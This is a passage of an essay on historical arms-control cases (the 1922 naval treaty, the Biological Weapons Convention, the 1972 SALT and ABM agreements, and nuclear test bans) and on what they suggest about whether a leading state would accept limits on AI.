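The treaty had no inspectors. Instead, it named every capital ship that each country could keep. A government replacing one had to tell the others the new ship's size and when it authorised the ship, laid the keel and finished building. A ship due for scrapping had to lose its guns, ammunition and fire-control equipment, along with either its armour or its engines, within six months. Its owner then had another year to sink it, break it up or convert it into a target.

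These rules could work without inspection because a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that arms control is more feasible when the rule is clear, when states can check compliance and when few states need to agree. Limits on battleships met all three conditions, the last because only three navies mattered much. A ship's weight was harder to check than its existence, and Buckley says there were small and large violations, with most of the serious ones in the 1930s. The British also complained that the Americans were improving their old battleships more than the treaty allowed.

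By contrast, Hughes's plan left out aircraft because commercial types were too easy to adapt for naval use. AI presents the same difficulty, since an army can also use a model or chip made for business.

### Cruisers and Pacific bases

Hughes also wanted to apply the ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France, offended by its small allowance of battleships, refused any numerical limit on the other classes. Britain would probably have blocked such a limit if France had not. The treaty therefore restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but let every country build as many as it wanted.

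Britain and Japan soon began large cruiser programmes. The United States built fewer cruisers and complained that the other two were acting against the spirit of the treaty, though its terms allowed the building. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain thought it needed between 50 and 70 cruisers. Congress authorised fifteen more in 1929, and the three main powers did not agree to limit the smaller classes of warship until they met in London in 1930.

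The ceiling on battleships moved some, but not all, of the competition elsewhere. Maurer thinks the cruiser race was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race it replaced. American naval spending stayed at around $350 million a year through the 1920s. Some of the money that would have gone into battleships went into two aircraft carriers and naval aviation. The treaty also limited carriers, but it allowed the United States 135,000 tons instead of the 80,000 that Hughes had first proposed.

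In return for accepting 60%, Japan also obtained a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could develop Hawaii but could not strengthen the Philippines or Guam, and Japan accepted similar restrictions on its outlying islands. A fleet loses strength when it fights thousands of miles from a dockyard, so the freeze made the American lead in tonnage much less useful near Japan. Maurer concludes that the agreement left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Washington gave up little at the time, because neither Congress nor the British government wanted to pay for major bases there.

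### Japan leaves

On the day Japan accepted the 60% ratio, Kato Kanji was heard shouting that war with America had begun. Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, a week after the treaty came into force. By then his opponents controlled the naval staff, and a revised Japanese defence policy called a clash with the United States inevitable. Japan still kept to the ratio in capital ships for years, and its government overruled the naval staff again at London in 1930. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japanese governments became less willing to overrule the naval staff.

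The treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in a short letter printed in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935). *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* states that the Japanese government wanted to end the ratio system. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

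The weaker state, which had the smaller allowance, ended the agreement by leaving it. This is not the form the problem of withdrawal usually takes. The United States, the leader, kept its promise until the end and tried to preserve the ratios at a last conference in 1936. It had often built less than the treaty allowed, and Maurer blames both the United States and Britain for rearming too slowly once the system was failing.

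### How good a counterexample is it?

The United States gave up a potential naval advantage in 1921, but it never had a decisive one. Britain would have responded by building new ships of its own, and each side would have known about the other's ships years before they were finished. Even with a larger fleet, the United States could not have dictated to Britain on every important question, and few people in either country wanted a war. The argument that a leader would refuse limits concerns a state that expects a decisive advantage, so this case refutes only the cruder claim that a state able to pull ahead always will.

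Scholars disagree about whether the treaty restrained the United States at all. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz has argued that it may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics would have prevented a battleship race anyway. Maurer counters that earlier attempts at an agreement had failed, that all three navies expected to go on building, and that after another year many of the American ships would have been too far along to give up easily. Three of them might have been finished within eighteen months.

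Congress's thrift in the later 1920s is poor evidence for Berkowitz's view, because by then the treaty had removed the main reason to build. The votes of 1921 suggest that without an agreement Congress would have paid for some of the fifteen ships, starting with those nearest completion, but probably not all. The United States therefore gave up a real lead under the treaty, but a smaller one than it had planned.

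If Congress had cut shipbuilding on its own, Britain and Japan would have remained free to build. Hughes got both of them to stop as well and ended their alliance. He could do this because the other governments did not know whether Congress would pay for the American ships. A leader that doubts it can fund its lead has good reason to trade it for limits on its rivals early, while they still expect the lead to last.

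Congress could have ended the battleship programme by refusing to fund it, but it would have to pass a law to stop privately funded AI companies.

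## Biological weapons: a leading programme given up in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons on terms that Truman had refused for the atomic bomb. The United States would destroy its weapons first, with no promise from any rival and no way to inspect rivals' programmes. A treaty made this commitment binding in 1975. The Soviet Union also joined the treaty, but secretly built a much larger programme than the American one had ever been.

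### What the United States had

The American programme began during the Second World War and kept growing after it. Franz, Parrott and Takafuji report in *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs* that by 1955 a plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas was producing stocks of the bacteria that cause brucellosis and tularemia. The programme's budget reached $38 million by fiscal year 1966, less than a tenth of what Groves had quoted for making atomic bombs twenty years earlier.

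Jonathan Tucker's *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of a history of the programme, lists seven agents in the stockpile of the late 1960s. Anthrax and tularemia bacteria were meant to kill, and three other microbes to incapacitate. The other two were toxins, poisons that living things produce. The army loaded the agents into bomblets and spray tanks, which it kept in refrigerated bunkers. It also had fungi for destroying crops.

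The United States had tested the weapons in large trials. According to Tucker, in 1964 a jet over the Pacific released clouds of bacteria upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. The largest cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare and confined research to defensive work such as immunisation. He asked the Defense Department how to dispose of existing stocks. He backed the principles of a British draft treaty but wanted to clarify its safeguards. In February 1970 he added toxins to the ban, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile.

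### A weapon the armed forces could do without

In April 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review behind the decision, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of the declassified papers. That October, National Security Council (NSC) staff summarised the results in a top secret paper and concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Germs take days to work, nobody can be sure how many people they will infect or where they will spread, and in an all-out war with the Soviet Union they would add little to nuclear weapons. Germs that only incapacitate might help against a poor country that had no defences and could not hit back, but only if the United States used them first.

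The staff set out four options, from keeping a full arsenal to doing defensive research only. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, favoured the last. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government on the subject, said in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that the chiefs disliked the precedent of giving up anything. He also recalled that the army's weapons developers had great trouble getting any of the services to want a germ weapon. Planners need to know what dose makes a person ill to work out how many aircraft to send. They had a good figure for tularemia because hundreds of religious objectors to military service had volunteered to be infected.

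Tucker rejects Nixon's public reasons, that germ weapons were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics. He points out that the weapons had behaved fairly predictably in field trials, and that none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. He is right that the weapons worked better than Nixon implied. But trials with monkeys show how far a cloud stays infectious much better than they show how many people in a city would die. Meselson argued in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1970), his testimony to senators from the previous April, that resistance to infection varies too much for anyone to predict deaths with confidence. He also thought that a germ that rarely spreads in nature might spread after an attack, perhaps through birds or rodents. An epidemic was therefore possible, though the danger was more speculative than Nixon made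 it sound.

The same review covered chemical weapons, which makes it possible to compare what officials thought of each weapon with what Nixon did about it.

| Weapon | What officials thought it was good for | What the United States gave up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethal germs | Nothing clearly defined | All weapons |
| Incapacitating germs | First use against a defenceless country | All weapons |
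| Toxins | No immediate use | All weapons, from February 1970 |
| Lethal chemicals | Retaliation, above all in Europe | First use only |
| Incapacitating chemicals | First use against a defenceless country | First use only |
| Tear gas | Fighting in Vietnam | Very little |

In general, the more useful a weapon seemed, the less of it Nixon gave up. Incapacitating chemicals were an exception, because he renounced only their first use even though the army had none that worked well. The United States had about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents, and the NSC staff thought Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger than American ones. Nixon did not give up these agents unilaterally, which would have been a much harder test of restraint.

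### Fear of a cheap weapon

Meselson had a different reason for wanting a ban. On a visit to the army's germ laboratories in 1963, he asked why they made anthrax spores, and a colonel told him that they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was why the United States should want nobody to have them. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asked Statecraft. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so a cheap way to kill a city's population would destroy an American advantage.

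This argument is compatible with the finding that germ weapons were useless, because weapons useless to one country could be valuable to another. Meselson told the senators that a germ attack on a nuclear power would be lunacy, because the victim would still have its missiles and could fire them back. But a small country without nuclear weapons might use germs to deter a stronger one. If the United States went on developing germ weapons, it would prove to such countries that the weapons worked.

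It is harder to show that this reasoning moved Nixon. Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", and thinks Nixon's renunciation was partly meant to mislead other countries into thinking germ weapons weren't worth the effort. Meselson wrote papers for his old friend Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, so the argument did reach the White House. The NSC staff noted that germ weapons were cheap and that almost any industrial nation could make them, but did not argue that an American renunciation would discourage anyone. They thought the political damage from keeping the weapons and the weapons' low military value were reason enough to give them up. As for toxins, Kissinger later told Meselson that the president had cared only about a passage on how he could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism without losing credibility.

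Fear that biological weapons would spread cannot explain why the United States accepted the same rule as everyone else. It worried at least as much about weaker states getting nuclear weapons, but negotiated a treaty that let it keep its own. A leading state that fears a technology will help weaker ones has a reason to want it banned for them. It will accept the ban for itself if it can do without the weapon, as the United States could with biological weapons in 1969, or if it cannot get others to agree to an unequal rule.

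### The sheep and the war in Vietnam

In March 1968 an aircraft tested a spray system for nerve gas at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and thousands of sheep died on the surrounding land. Meselson put the number at about 6,000 and their average distance from the test at 30 miles, while Tucker gives 3,000. The apparent cause was the nerve agent VX, a chemical weapon rather than a biological one.

The deaths still hurt the germ programme, because the public and most politicians treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the full report of the review, begins its account of the controversy with incidents in testing, transport, disposal and overseas storage, then turns to American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) describes growing pressure on Nixon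 over both, at home and abroad. Tucker suspects that Nixon gave up germ weapons partly to deflect this criticism while keeping the option of modernising the chemical arsenal, which mattered more to the Pentagon.

If so, protest against chemical weapons led the United States to give up its biological ones. The protest made it politically difficult for Nixon to do nothing, and he responded with the concession that the armed forces would miss least. The United States continued to use tear gas in Vietnam under some restrictions.

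The programme had also endangered Americans directly. In September 1950 the military sprayed two kinds of bacteria over the San Francisco Bay area to study how a germ attack would spread. It believed the bacteria were harmless, but Franz and colleagues report more infections with one of them in sprayed communities over the next few years. The military thought this was a coincidence, and many civilian doctors disagreed. The full extent of such tests stayed secret until it came out in Congress in 1977. Voters therefore could not object to the risks that affected them most, and the tests can explain little of the public pressure in 1969.

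### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 the Soviet Union wanted a single ban on chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it agreed to a separate biological treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Members may not develop, make or stockpile biological weapons or toxins for hostile use, but may keep the amounts of biological agents and toxins they need for protective or other peaceful purposes. The US Senate gave its consent in December 1974, and the treaty came into force on 26 March 1975. Its ban applies equally to all members, but by then the United States had almost nothing to give up, because its biological weapons no longer existed.

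The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, which Baruch had tried to remove for atomic violations. The line between permitted and forbidden work is also blurred, because a scientist testing a vaccine may need the germ it protects against. In October 1969, American officials had asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research in their own policy paper. Kissinger's secret order carrying out Nixon's decision, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, provided for a yearly review of American research, but the reviewers were also American officials.

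The Soviet government broke the treaty from the start. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025), a history of early genetic engineering, mentions a Soviet programme called FERMENT that was using recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together in a laboratory) to develop weapons before the treaty took effect. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat and continued the weapons programme. According to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*, President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had existed since the treaty began and was still active.

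Nixon had assured Americans that their intelligence agencies would watch what other countries were doing, although his staff had told him that intelligence on germ weapons was "necessarily very limited" and that the threat was undetectable. The United States could accept this risk because a country that cheated would gain little. The United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and having its own germ weapons would not have helped it detect or stop one. The Soviet violation was enormous, but it never let Moscow dictate to the United States.

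Meselson repeats a defence of such treaties that he heard from a former Soviet negotiator. When officials meet to discuss a secret weapons programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. That question may well stop some governments, though it did not stop the Soviet government. Tucker thinks that many more states would have sought germ weapons if the United States had kept its programme, but nobody can prove this. Iraq, a weaker state without nuclear weapons, did build germ weapons in the 1980s.

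Members of the convention later spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose defensive research and company secrets. Meselson, a former member of the American delegation, blames the drug manufacturers' association for assuming that visits would harm its members. He says Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, told him that he would have welcomed visits to factories, since they have few secrets worth stealing, but would not have let inspectors into the research laboratories.

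The United States kept to a limit on its biological weapons for decades but refused a system for checking it, even though it said it had no such weapons to hide. A leading state may object more to inspection than to the limit itself.

### How far AI resembles germ weapons

AI partly fits this pattern. A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to copy, and a small state or criminal group with a stolen or freely published model could do things that once needed a large staff of experts. The leader could then lose some of its advantage. It may also fear accidents with its own systems, as Americans feared accidents with nerve gas, though Sverdlovsk shows that a secretive government can have an accident and continue its programme.

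AI is more valuable to a state than biological weapons were. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from past cases that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable, and they compare AI to electricity because it has so many uses. The United States could give up anthrax because it had hydrogen bombs. It has no substitute for AI in its economy and armed forces, so fear that AI will spread is more likely to make it seek unequal rules like those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

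Narrower bans look more promising. A state that has already renounced biological weapons would lose little by forbidding AI systems that help people make them, and it would gain if other states did the same. The limits of such a ban would be hard to define, as they are in the 1972 treaty, because some of the relevant research also serves medicine.

Verification would matter more for AI than it did for biological weapons. The United States remained secure despite missing a secret anthrax plant, but missing a secret AI project might endanger it, if AI can give a decisive advantage at all. Inspectors looking for such a project would want to see data centres and research laboratories, and even Vagelos would have kept research laboratories closed.

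## The 1972 missile agreements: one lead left free and one limit later abandoned

In November 1969 Nixon renounced germ weapons, which the armed forces could do without. That month his negotiators also met Soviet diplomats in Helsinki to discuss long-range nuclear missiles, which both countries considered essential. These Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Neither limited how many warheads a missile could carry, and the United States was several years ahead in putting multiple warheads on one missile.

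### Several warheads on one missile

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several nuclear warheads and sends each to a different target. President Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965. The United States stopped building land-based missiles at 1,054. Kieninger (2016) writes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that MIRVs were a cheap way to double or triple the number of warheads on them. The Pentagon also wanted MIRVs to overwhelm any Soviet missile defence.

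But MIRVs made it more attractive to strike first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile has one warhead, the attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy the other side's 100, twice as many as it has. If every missile has three warheads, the attacker needs only 67, and it has 33 left when the other side has none. In a crisis, both governments would then have a reason to fire first. MIRVs on submarines are less dangerous in this respect because submarines are hard to find.

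### A ban on terms the other side would refuse

A MIRV ban would have been easy to verify, but only for a short time. Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, but once a missile was in its silo, outsiders could not tell how many warheads it had. The United States made its first MIRV test flight in August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs, and it planned 21 more flights over the next year. A ban on testing therefore had to come before the summer of 1970.

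Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, proposed a plan called "Stop Where We Are", under which both countries would freeze their missile launchers and give up MIRVs and missile defences. He argued partly that the American lead would not last. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviets could put eight warheads on each SS-9, their heaviest missile, so 400 of them could send 3,200 warheads against about a thousand Minuteman silos. Two of Kissinger's aides came to support the plan, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird agreed until September that a MIRV ban was in the American interest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan to the Soviets.

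In April 1969, Senator Edward Brooke asked Nixon for a moratorium on testing. A year later the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution calling for an immediate halt to deploying offensive and defensive weapons. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger responded with an offer designed to satisfy Congress but be unacceptable to Moscow. The Soviet Union replied with an equally lopsided counteroffer.

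| | American proposal, April 1970 | Soviet proposal, April 1970 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Under the American terms, the United States would have kept the results of a nearly complete test programme and could have gone on making MIRVs for storage, while the Soviet Union could not have started testing. Under the Soviet terms, the United States would have stopped production while the Soviet Union tested until it caught up.

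Washington also knew that Moscow would refuse inspectors. John McCloy, who chaired the president's outside advisory committee on arms control, thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without them, and Kissinger's scientific advisers agreed. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) adds that the United States demanded inspection of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early warning radars. These demands had some logic, since a country without MIRVs would have more to fear from a secret missile defence. But Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the offer would give the administration the "positive public posture" of having favoured broad limits.

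According to an article in the CIA's files, the United States finished its MIRV flight tests in June 1970 and deployed its first Minuteman III missiles with MIRVs the same month. After that, a test ban would have held back only the Soviet Union.

### How the lead ended

The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and 740 submarine missiles, compared with 1,054 and 656 for the United States. The White House justified the Soviet advantage in missiles by counting warheads. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the American missiles amounted to about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep this lead for the length of the agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs too.

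In the spring of 1973, Kissinger warned Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that unlimited Soviet MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. Nixon approved a proposal under which the United States would stop at 350 land-based missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union would have none, but could keep its larger total number of missiles. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, flatly rejected it in May. That August, Kissinger privately called the American position on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

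The Soviets began testing MIRVs that summer and deploying them in 1974, and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force. By the early 1980s they had 308 SS-18s, the successor to the SS-9, with up to ten warheads each, while a Minuteman III carried three. That made about 3,000 warheads on heavy missiles, so Smith's agency had predicted the number nearly correctly, but a few years too early. The historian Pavel Podvig later found that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy the Minuteman force, so the danger was probably smaller than Americans feared. American officials did not know this and spent years looking for a way to base a new missile where it would survive an attack.

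In December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970" (Kissinger, 1974, *The Vladivostok accord*). He was briefing them on a tentative deal that President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had reached on 24 November, which would have allowed each side 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. Arms Control Wonk dates the remark to 3 December but places the briefing in Vladivostok, which must be a slip, because the summit there had ended nine days earlier. In 1979, Kissinger told senators that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs.

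He knew about the problem by 1970, although the remark suggests that he had overlooked it. On 13 July that year he sent Nixon a memorandum on how vulnerable American missiles would become once the Soviets had MIRVs. Edmund Muskie, who was a senator at the time, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* that the Senate had also warned Kissinger and that he had ignored it.

Kissinger gave his reasons in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time. During the Vietnam War, MIRVs were the one new offensive programme that Congress was funding, and the Soviets were adding missiles quickly. He and Nixon also doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. Fear of losing the lead had little effect here, although it ought to make a leader more willing to accept limits. Officials knew that the Soviets would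 probably catch up, but expected this to take long enough that the years of advantage seemed worth having. They worried more about what Congress would fund the following year.

Kissinger's other defence was that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban. The Soviet delegation did stay silent on MIRVs in Helsinki, and in 1964 the Soviet Union had rejected a freeze on missiles because it was behind. It might well have refused a test ban in 1969 for the same reason. But Nixon had not allowed his own delegates to raise the subject or to explore Soviet views. Smith thought the Soviets were waiting for Congress to make the Americans speak first. The Soviets also wanted strict limits on missile defence, which the United States could have offered in exchange. Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether they would have accepted Smith's plan. Washington never asked them, just as it never asked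 about a halt to atomic bomb production in 1946.

### Why both sides gave up missile defence

Missile defence at that time used radars to track incoming warheads and nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy them. The Soviets were building such a system around Moscow. In March 1969 Nixon announced an American one called Safeguard, with twelve planned sites, some near missile silos.

In a memorandum of May 1969, reproduced in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on missile defence was "probably not in our interest", partly because it would help the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. Three years later he was defending strict limits on missile defence before Congress. He explained that if one country built defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, and the first would then want larger defences.

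That argument had been available in 1969, so it can't fully explain his change of mind. Senate opposition was a large part of the reason. In August 1969 an amendment to stop Safeguard failed on a 50–50 tie. Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against it too, though the tie had already defeated it, according to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*. A year later an attempt to cut $322.2 million for additional sites failed 47 to 52, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*. By January 1971 Kissinger's staff saw a risk of losing Safeguard altogether.

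They also thought it barely worked. Against the worst Soviet threat they could foresee for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save about ten Minuteman missiles. Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the sites and wanted them mainly for bargaining. The CIA noticed in 1970 that the Soviets had cut back their own plans for defending Moscow, probably because an attacker could defeat the system by firing enough warheads at it. According to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Soviets also favoured an agreement on defences alone because it would let them go on modernising their missiles.

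During the treaty negotiations, in April 1970, the United States offered to limit each country's missile defenses to its capital. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger probably expected a refusal, much as Lodge had expected Britain and Japan to refuse in 1921. The Soviets showed interest at once, which was awkward for the Americans. Kissinger said of the offer, "I can't understand how it happened". Congress did not want to pay for a site in Washington and was paying for sites in North Dakota and Montana instead, so the Americans proposed four sites for themselves and one for the Soviets. The Soviet delegates found this absurd, and the Americans came down to three, then two.

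The final treaty set the same limit for both sides, two missile-defense sites each, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. The Soviets kept their site at Moscow, and Congress soon closed the American one in North Dakota. The United States had given up defenses it could hardly have built. Kissinger's office, in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), expected critics to say that the treaty left "a worthless ICBM defense and useless Washington defense that no one wants".

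The treaty went further in restricting future technology. It banned any defence of the whole national territory, and the development of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Nixon made one exception, for work by either side on lasers at fixed sites on land. These interested American researchers, and he told the delegation not to discuss futuristic systems in detail in case the Soviets noticed that interest. Each side would check on the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 in August 1972.

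### The treaty after the Soviet Union

Both countries strained the treaty in the 1980s. Reagan wanted a defence based partly in space, and his lawyers reinterpreted the text to allow its development. Former negotiators objected, and the Clinton administration later restored the original reading. The Soviets built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. They admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear it down.

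After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia was too poor to match a large American programme. In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, and the following March the Senate voted 97 to 3 to make it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty to permit one, but Russia refused, and he left the decision to his successor.

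George W. Bush's officials said openly that their plans, which included interceptor silos in Alaska and research on a laser in space, would violate the treaty, and they did not try to reinterpret it. In November 2001, Burr cited reports that the two governments were close to a deal to cut offensive weapons and allow more American tests while leaving the treaty in place. On 13 December Bush instead gave Russia six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. He said it belonged to the Cold War and hindered the government from protecting Americans against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. Joining had required the Senate's consent, but Bush withdrew on his own authority. Thirty-two members of the House sued to stop him, and a judge dismissed the case.

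The threat from North Korea explains why Washington wanted more freedom to test and build, but not as well why Bush preferred no treaty to a looser one. Under a deal that covered only testing, he would later have needed Moscow's permission to deploy. He could leave the treaty instead because Russia had little to threaten him with.

President Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, he and Bush signed a treaty to cut each country's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. But on 14 June, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The Russian parliament had approved START II only on condition that the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. START II had never come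 into force and might never have done so, but it was the closest the two countries came to reversing the 1970 decision.

Russia's stronger reply came much later, in March 2018, when Putin presented a new heavy missile, a hypersonic glide vehicle that manoeuvres on its way to the target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the nuclear-powered torpedo that Fearon discusses. He called them a response to the American withdrawal. That was partly an excuse, since Soviet engineers had begun work on a glide vehicle in the 1980s and the 44 American interceptors in Alaska and California were far too few to stop a Russian attack. But missile designers have to plan for what the other side may build over several decades. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against attack by any adversary, including interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty would have prohibited.

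### The two technologies compared

In 1972 the United States refused to limit MIRVs (missiles carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target), a technology that worked and gave it a clear lead. It agreed to limit missile defences, which did not work well and which Congress might have stopped funding anyway. When it later became the only country able to afford a large missile defence, it abandoned that limit. This case fits the view that a leader will not bind itself, and fits it much better than the Washington Naval Treaty does.

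The United States left the treaty partly because Russia had grown weaker and partly because American opinion had changed. Russia could still have destroyed the United States in 2001, but it could no longer respond to a withdrawal by building thousands of extra missiles. The old argument that a shield would only provoke a larger attack therefore lost much of its force in Washington. The Senate that split evenly over Safeguard had been tired of an unpopular war, whereas the Senate of 1999 was worried about a North Korean rocket. If the Soviet Union had survived as an equal, the United States might still have wanted defences against North Korea, but it would probably have negotiated for them.

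The best time to ban MIRVs was early, before the Americans had used their lead, because other countries could watch the tests but not count the warheads afterwards. In 1969, however, the administration took ten months to settle its opening position for the talks, and the test flights continued throughout. Timing may matter for limits on AI for a similar reason, since outsiders could probably detect a large training run more easily than a copy of the finished model.

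## Nuclear test bans: public pressure and the Senate

Opposition in Congress helped push Nixon to limit missile defences. Voters and Congress had even more influence over nuclear testing, sometimes in favour of limits and sometimes against them. They helped end American tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and underground in 1992. But in 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty that would have barred other countries from running the kind of tests the American lead depended on.

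### Fallout and the treaty of 1963

A nuclear test in the open air spreads radioactive dust, or fallout, over a wide area. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. A few years later, scientists in St. Louis found radioactive strontium from the tests in children's baby teeth. *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, traces the treaty to worries about health and the environment, along with a wish to limit the arms race. Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive show that American negotiators were also thinking about their allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

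The talks stalled for years because the United States and Britain wanted international inspectors to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union did not want them on its territory. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the negotiators avoided this dispute by leaving underground tests out. They then took only 12 days in July 1963 to agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

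Americans who feared fallout did not necessarily trust a treaty with the Soviet Union. According to the library, the public was fearful and the Senate divided when President Kennedy began to argue for one. Time's *Foreign Relations* reports that the Senate held nearly three weeks of hearings and eleven days of formal debate before approving the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. To win over the military, Kennedy had promised to continue underground tests, maintain strong weapons laboratories and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests.

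He kept the first promise, and underground testing increased after the treaty, according to EBSCO. Most of the more than 1,000 American tests came after 1963. The treaty removed the fallout that frightened voters but left the weapons programme largely intact. That probably weakened the pressure for a complete ban, which took another 33 years to negotiate.

### Congress stops the tests

By 1991 the Soviet Union had almost stopped testing. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium that October. Boris Yeltsin extended it and asked the United States to do the same, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019). President George H. W. Bush wanted to keep testing, so members of both parties in Congress set out to stop him by law.

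The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* records that the House of Representatives voted 237 to 167 in June 1992 for a one-year moratorium on nuclear tests. In August the Senate voted 68 to 26 for a stronger measure. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reports that 17 Republicans joined 51 Democrats. The Senate's version banned tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 over the next three and a quarter years, solely to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons. It banned all tests after 30 September 1996 unless a former Soviet republic carried one out. The final law widened this exception to a test by any foreign state.

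Bush could have vetoed the bill. The Senate majority was large enough to override him, but the House vote in June had been 33 short of two thirds. But the moratorium's sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that also paid for the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator in Texas, Bush's home state. Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, said he was pleased with the collider's funding. He signed the bill a month before an election, and The Independent called him reluctant.

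The moratorium stopped the leading state from testing when its president wanted to continue, and Congress could impose it with an ordinary law. But Congress acted after the Cold War had ended and the main rival had already stopped testing, so the moratorium is much weaker evidence of what Congress would do while a rival was catching up.

### A treaty that favoured the leader

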